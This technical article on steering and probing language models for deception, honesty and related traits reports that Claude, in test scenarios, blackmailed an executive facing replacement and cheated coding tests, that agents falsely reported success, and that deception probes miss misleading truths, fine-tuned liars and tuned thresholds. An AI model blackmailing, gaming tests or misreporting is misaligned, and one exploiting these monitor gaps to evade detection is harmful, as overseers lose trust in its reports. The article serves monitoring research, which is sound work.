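A filter scales what is already in the activation, so it doesn't favor either pole. Suppose the horizontal axis runs from deceptive to honest and has a gain of 0.9, while the vertical axis carries unrelated content and has a gain of 0.1. An honest reply at (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.1), and a deceptive one at (−1, 1) becomes (−0.9, 0.1). The trait now stands out more against the unrelated content in both replies, but the deceptive reply is still deceptive.

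*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* compared such a filter, fitted to positive and negative text together, with ordinary mean-difference vectors in Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how often steering strengthened the prompt's own sentiment in the response, so a win on a negative prompt means a more negative response.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from negative to positive | 0.64 | 0.16 |
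| The same vector reversed | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Two-pole filter | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The 0.16 is a failure only if the goal is to amplify both poles. An engineer who wants a more positive model would want a vector that rarely makes responses more negative. The filter's 0.48 on negative prompts is no better than the 0.5 we would expect from random changes, so this test shows amplification only for positive sentiment. We also can't use the test to distinguish removing negativity from adding positivity, because each response's score is its probability of being positive minus its probability of being negative.

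Blending the filtered activation with the original was more stable than adding a fixed vector. It produced degenerate text, judged by excessive length, in 13% of the settings tested, compared with 30% for a vector from neutral text to the average of both poles and 58% for the average activation itself. This fits the concern that a fixed shift can push activations to values the model never normally produces. But replacing the activation with its filtered version failed in 38% of settings, so filtering doesn't guarantee stable text.

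In their later paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues amplified activations around the midpoint *c* between two sets of examples:

new activation = *x* + *tC*(*x* − *c*)

where *C* is the filter and *t* sets the strength. A filter with 20 directions, fitted to both poles, raised the evidence for each pole on its own examples in all 30 combinations of model and test condition. When the researchers fitted the filter to one pole and neutral text, both poles improved in only 7 of the 30. The two-pole gains were about 0.03 standardized units, roughly a tenth of the shift that adding a bipolar vector produced toward its favored pole.

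A large shared component would explain why the choice of contrast matters so much. Suppose the poles are at (1, *m*) and (−1, *m*), where *m* is the size of the shared component, and neutral text is at the origin. The vector from neutral text to the first pole is (1, *m*), and the midpoint is (0.5, *m*/2). Relative to that midpoint, the second pole is at (−1.5, *m*/2), and its dot product with the vector is −1.5 + *m*²/2. If *m* is greater than √3, or about 1.7, this is positive, so amplifying along the vector pushes the second pole toward the first and weakens the second trait. With fixed addition, the presence-absence vector had only 19% of the bipolar vector's effect, which corresponds to an *m* of about 5 if the rest of the vector is shared activity and not noise or differences in topic.

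The researchers also had a language model compare steered responses with unsteered ones. The full filter strengthened the expression of the input's own pole 47% of the time, and a filter with one direction did so 50% of the time, so the extra directions were unnecessary for this purpose. Adding a fixed mean-difference vector succeeded only 13% of the time, with ties counted as failures. Prompting the model to express the trait more strongly worked 74% of the time.

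Neither kind of amplification suits an engineer who wants honesty, because strengthening both poles would make deceptive replies more deceptive. A filter's complement, which keeps what the filter would suppress, is a soft form of removal. If the engineer fits it to honest and deceptive text together, it will weaken both traits. Removal can also damage related concepts. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues calculate from the overlap between the main directions that completely removing the depression directions would leave 67–78% of the squared length of the sentiment directions.

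### Raising and lowering emotions in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their emotion vectors in situations where it might misbehave. In one, an AI agent at a company learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of the model for this scenario because the final version too often recognized it as a test. In another scenario, Claude had to write code that adds up lists faster than is normally possible, but it could pass the tests with a shortcut that fails on other lists. The vectors were 5% as long as a typical activation.

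| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Away from desperation | 0% | 0% |
| Toward calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

By these rates, desperation and calm are opposites, but the coding transcripts differ depending on which one is steered. Claude cheated without any visible emotion when steered toward desperation, while steering it away from calm filled its reasoning with capital letters and exclamations. In the blackmail scenario, doubling the strength of steering away from calm often led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company instead of threatening the executive.

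Centering helps explain why subtracting calm is not the same as adding desperation. Because the 171 centered emotion vectors add up to zero,

−*c*_calm = the sum of the other 170 centered vectors

Steering away from calm therefore pushes toward a mixture of all the other emotions, and desperation is only one of them. Removing the directions found in neutral transcripts does not change this, because the removal applies the same linear operation to every vector.

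Other results are even harder to place on a line from bad emotions to good ones. Steering toward either happiness or sadness made blackmail less common. Steering away from nervousness made blackmail more common, and Claude expressed few moral reservations, so an unpleasant emotion seems to have supported good behavior. Mild steering toward anger increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because Claude exposed the affair in a rage and had nothing left to threaten. The stronger steering would therefore look safer than the mild steering if only the blackmail rate were measured.

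Sofroniew and colleagues also scored Claude's replies to users with implausible beliefs for sycophancy and harshness. Steering toward the happy, loving or calm vectors made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The desperate, angry and afraid vectors also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidence and selective memory could create that impression. Strong steering toward "loving" made it encourage the belief, and equally strong steering away from "loving" made its explanation blunter. Steering away from "calm" made it swear at the user, tell them they were having a mental breakdown and urge them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

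The best of these replies combined warmth with disagreement, so it fell at neither end of a line from loving to cold. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree warmly, as a trusted adviser would. Since researchers have changed sycophantic agreement and praise separately in other models, a vector for agreeing with false claims may be a better target than one for warmth.

### Choosing an operation

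| Geometry | Operation that fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One signed axis | Subtract the bad trait or add the good one | Removal stops at neutral and erases the good trait |
| Two unrelated directions | Remove the bad trait, then add the good one separately | Subtraction pushes neutral replies to an unfamiliar place |
| Partly opposed, with a shared component | Shift along *s*, half the difference between the poles | Removing the bad trait also weakens the good one |
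| Several features on each side | Remove each bad feature separately | A vector for one kind of deception misses the others |

To find out which row applies, an engineer can first subtract deception while the chatbot gives neutral replies. Removal can't settle the question here because it should leave neutral replies almost unchanged under every hypothesis. If subtraction makes the chatbot mention unprompted that the gearbox is failing, the two traits are at least partly opposed. If it only makes the text strange or has no effect, honesty probably needs its own vector. The engineer can also test removal on honest replies, which should stay intact if the directions are unrelated but become less honest if the traits share an axis.

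When the geometry is unknown, the bipolar vector is a reasonable choice for replies that are already deceptive, because it moves their average to the honest average in every case. Applying it only to those replies would avoid the damage that Im and Li found in answers that were already good, but this requires a monitor that can detect a deceptive reply before the model finishes writing it.

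## What can a monitor infer from a low score on a bad trait?

A low deception score is evidence of honesty only if the monitor gives honest replies lower scores than neutral ones. Otherwise, it shows only that the monitor did not detect deception, which means little if the monitor often misses it. The newest probes are very good at detecting false statements, but a reply that misleads using only true statements can still get a low score.

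### Scores and thresholds

A linear monitor computes a probe's score for each token of a reply, usually averages the scores, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Engineers commonly set the threshold by scoring ordinary chat replies and choosing a value that only 1% of them exceed. If the scores of these replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 2.33.

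Suppose deceptive replies score about +3. If honesty and deception are opposite ends of one axis, honest replies score about −3. Only about one neutral reply in 740 scores that low, so a score of −3 is good evidence of honesty. If honesty and deception are separate features and the probe measures only deception, honest and neutral replies both score about 0, so a low score can't distinguish them.

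A probe trained on deceptive and honest examples may in effect subtract honesty from deception. Honest replies then score below neutral ones even if the two traits are separate features. A very low score from such a probe is evidence of honesty, but a score near 0 is ambiguous. An alarm that only checks whether the score is above a threshold discards this information, because scores of −3 and 0 are both below it.

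### A misleading answer that scores zero

The car dealer's chatbot could distract the buyer from the failing gearbox by saying, truthfully, "It has had only one owner." If an engineer has an honesty probe and a deception probe, each trained against neutral text, the reply might score +3 for honesty because it is accurate and +3 for deception because it conceals the fault. The table uses invented scores and assumes that the two traits are separate features.

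| Reply | Honesty probe | Deception probe | Signed score (honesty minus deception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The gearbox is failing." | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| "It is in perfect condition." | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| "It has had only one owner." | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| "It is a blue estate with five doors." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The misleading reply has the same signed score as the neutral one. Scoring each token separately would not help, because the same words are both true and misleading. With two one-sided scores, each reply has a different pair of scores, and a monitor can flag the misleading reply from its deception score alone.

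If honesty and deception were a single signed axis, no reply could score +3 on both probes, because each score would be the negative of the other. But two high scores don't prove that a reply is misleading, since a shared component, such as making a factual claim, could raise both. If plainly honest replies also score high on the deception probe, a shared component is the more likely explanation.

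### How much deception do probes miss?

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe that later studies often use as a baseline. Its training data pairs each factual statement with both an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe reads only the start of each statement, such as "The blue whale is the", so it must rely on the instruction's effect rather than the statement's truth.

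The probe reportedly detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

They also tested their own version of the probe on models fine-tuned to lie about a hidden behavior, such as fabricating citations. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.52 on the fine-tuned models, close to guessing. The median AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. An AUROC of 0.75 means some threshold would give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65, so part of the failure came from using a threshold set on ordinary chat.

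A low score can be a warning sign. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the baseline probe on questions that pressure a model to contradict facts it knows. The AUROC was 0.374, so lies tended to get lower deception scores than honest answers. In one case, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

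In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. They tested them on transcripts of AI agents doing everyday tasks, including some in which the agent falsely reported success. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but when the threshold was set so that 1% of neutral turns exceeded it, the probe caught only 18.9% of the 37 runs with false claims. When 2% of neutral turns were allowed to exceed the threshold, it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. Many of these runs evidently scored just below the strictest threshold.

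The value of a missing alarm depends on this detection rate. If 1% of replies are deceptive, the chance that an unflagged reply is deceptive is

0.01 × (1 − detection rate) / [0.01 × (1 − detection rate) + 0.99 × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Chance that an unflagged reply is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 96% | 0.04% |
| 73.2% | 0.27% |
| 18.9% | 0.82% |

With the lowest detection rate, the missing alarm barely changes the original 1%.

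The test by Zhang and colleagues provides little evidence about concealment, since only two of the 39 deceptive runs involved anything other than a false claim. The probes also read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, so they could detect signs of deception in the text but not Gemini's internal state.

A threshold can also stop working when developers update the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate while the AUROC hardly moved. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target. An engineer who doesn't reset the threshold could mistake a general drop in scores for an improvement in honesty.

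### Asking the model about its own answer

The strongest recent results come from probes for statements that the model knows to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from a dataset in which half the transcripts contain such a statement. In most of the data, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both honest and deceptive replies are followed by truthful answers in some transcripts and false ones in others, so the earlier reply alone does not reveal the label.

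They then monitored agents that had secret instructions to pursue a second task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored both possible answers. Let *c* be the part of the score that comes from the context, and let *t* be positive if a denial would be false and negative if it would be true:

- score for denying it: *c* + *t*
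- score for admitting it: *c* − *t*
- difference: 2*t*

If an innocent conversation about fraud has *c* = 4 and *t* = −1, the truthful denial scores +3, which would trigger a false alarm by itself. Subtracting the two scores removes the effect of the topic and gives −2, which correctly points to honesty.

On SHADE-Arena, a set of agent tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly do not try to detect statements that are true but misleading. For example, "yes" is arguably the correct answer to a follow-up question about whether "It has had only one owner" was truthful, so the reply could get a low score.

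A more specific question, such as "Did you leave out a fault you knew about?", would make a denial false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests asking follow-up questions like this and checking the model's answers with a falsehood detector. The question also changes what a low score means, because the remark about the blue estate leaves out the fault too. Denying the omission would be false, even though the remark itself would be neutral on a deception probe.

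A low score can also depend on the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. In the free-user role, the model may not represent itself as having the goal, so its denial may not be a lie. The low score would then correctly indicate that the denial wasn't a lie, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model lacks the hidden behavior.

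### Predicting traits before the reply

A monitor can use persona vectors to flag a trait before the model writes anything. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built an interface that predicts a chatbot's personality from the designer's system prompt. They projected Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activation at the prompt's last token onto vectors for eight traits. To check the scores, they had another model write 25 prompts per trait, requesting levels of that trait from 1 to 5.

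| Traits | Share of variance in the score that the requested level explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| hallucination | 0.34 |

These figures measure how well the scores track what a prompt requests, not how the chatbot later behaves. They may also be somewhat optimistic, because Karny and colleagues used the same kind of regression to choose the best layer.

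The interface treats opposite traits as two ends of one axis. It displays a sycophancy score of −0.3 as 0.3 for "Honest" and 0 for "Sycophantic", and it labels negative hallucination scores "Truthful". But a prompt for a cold or insulting chatbot could also produce a negative sycophancy score. A score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean neutral either, because the calculation does not subtract the score of a neutral prompt. If it did, "Less sycophantic than a neutral prompt" would be a safer label for negative scores.

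### Reading harmfulness and refusal separately

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* proposes Latent Guard, a monitor that classifies a request by the model's harmfulness signal at the end of the request, before the refusal signal forms. Keeping the two signals separate helps because a request with a low refusal score may still be harmful. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal high.

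Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard also helped identify harmless requests that Qwen2 wrongly refused.

A low harm score does not prove that a request is harmless. Latent Guard missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, all of which were harmful. In other models, requests disguised as code and some reworded jailbreaks also had low harm scores.

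### What the negative examples teach a probe

A probe's negative examples, which it learns to score low, matter as much as its positive ones. Suppose honesty, deception, making a factual claim and talking about cars are four separate features, each with a strength of 1 when present. The table shows how a mean-difference probe's scores change with the negative examples when the positive examples are deceptive replies about cars.

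| Negative examples | Honest claim | Deceptive claim | Misleading truth | Neutral remark about a car | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims about cars | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral remarks about cars | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Half honest claims, half neutral remarks | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With honest negatives, the signals that honest and deceptive replies share cancel out, but the misleading truth scores as neutral. With neutral negatives, the probe detects the misleading truth but also gives honest claims a positive score. With recipes as negatives, the probe partly detects talk about cars. The half-and-half mixture works best here because honest and neutral replies both score 0, while both kinds of deception score higher.

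The examples used to train a probe can determine what it detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions as a normal assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther. Many existing probes separated true answers from false ones, but the system prompt also differed between the two groups. When both answers followed the same character prompt, the average AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe across 15 characters fell from 0.862 to 0.438 in Llama 3.3 70B.

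In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, a model told to use square brackets might answer 7 + 6 with "(13)" or "[11]". A probe trained on true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.105, so it mostly tracked whether the answer followed the instruction. The researchers then added training examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, and examples from another topic. The new probe scored 1.000 on this test, and 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

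*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why such examples are necessary. If the instructions call for the true answer in every training example, a truth probe and an obedience probe have identical labels and are the same probe. When the instructions call for lies, an AUROC of 0.3 for truth is an AUROC of 0.7 for the prescribed answer, so a low truth score does not show that the model no longer represents which answer is true.

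Natarajan and colleagues varied the training prompts. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Because they changed both prompts in each pair, the result does not isolate the effect of the negative examples.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad come closer to testing neutral examples in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). They added statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can't know to be true or false. Across 16 models, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified them as one or the other. Results were better with separate probes for true, false and neither.

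The directions for true and false were also not exact opposites. The model could still have a signed truth axis, because each probe also learned to exclude the invented statements. If familiar names activate a feature that invented names do not, both directions will contain that feature, which raises their cosine above −1.

### One probe or two?

A single signed probe is simpler than two separate probes and needs less data and only one threshold. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that a linear probe takes almost no compute to run and can learn from tens to hundreds of labeled examples. Training the signed probe on matched honest and deceptive replies cancels signals from topic and format, and no one has to decide which replies count as neutral. If two probes can both raise alarms and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, together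 they could flag up to 2% of ordinary replies.

For a model that answers only "true" or "false" to simple statements, one signed score should be enough, because no answer is neutral or mixed. A chatbot that can evade, omit or mislead needs a separate deception score. Training one may still be possible when examples of deception are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with only one to ten examples of the bad behavior, adding many negative examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

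For the car dealer's chatbot, the engineer could train the deception probe to distinguish deceptive replies from both honest and neutral ones, and use only that probe to raise alarms. The honesty probe would help interpret the replies that don't raise an alarm. If both scores are low after a buyer asks about faults, the chatbot has probably not disclosed anything, and the system could ask it directly whether it left out a fault.
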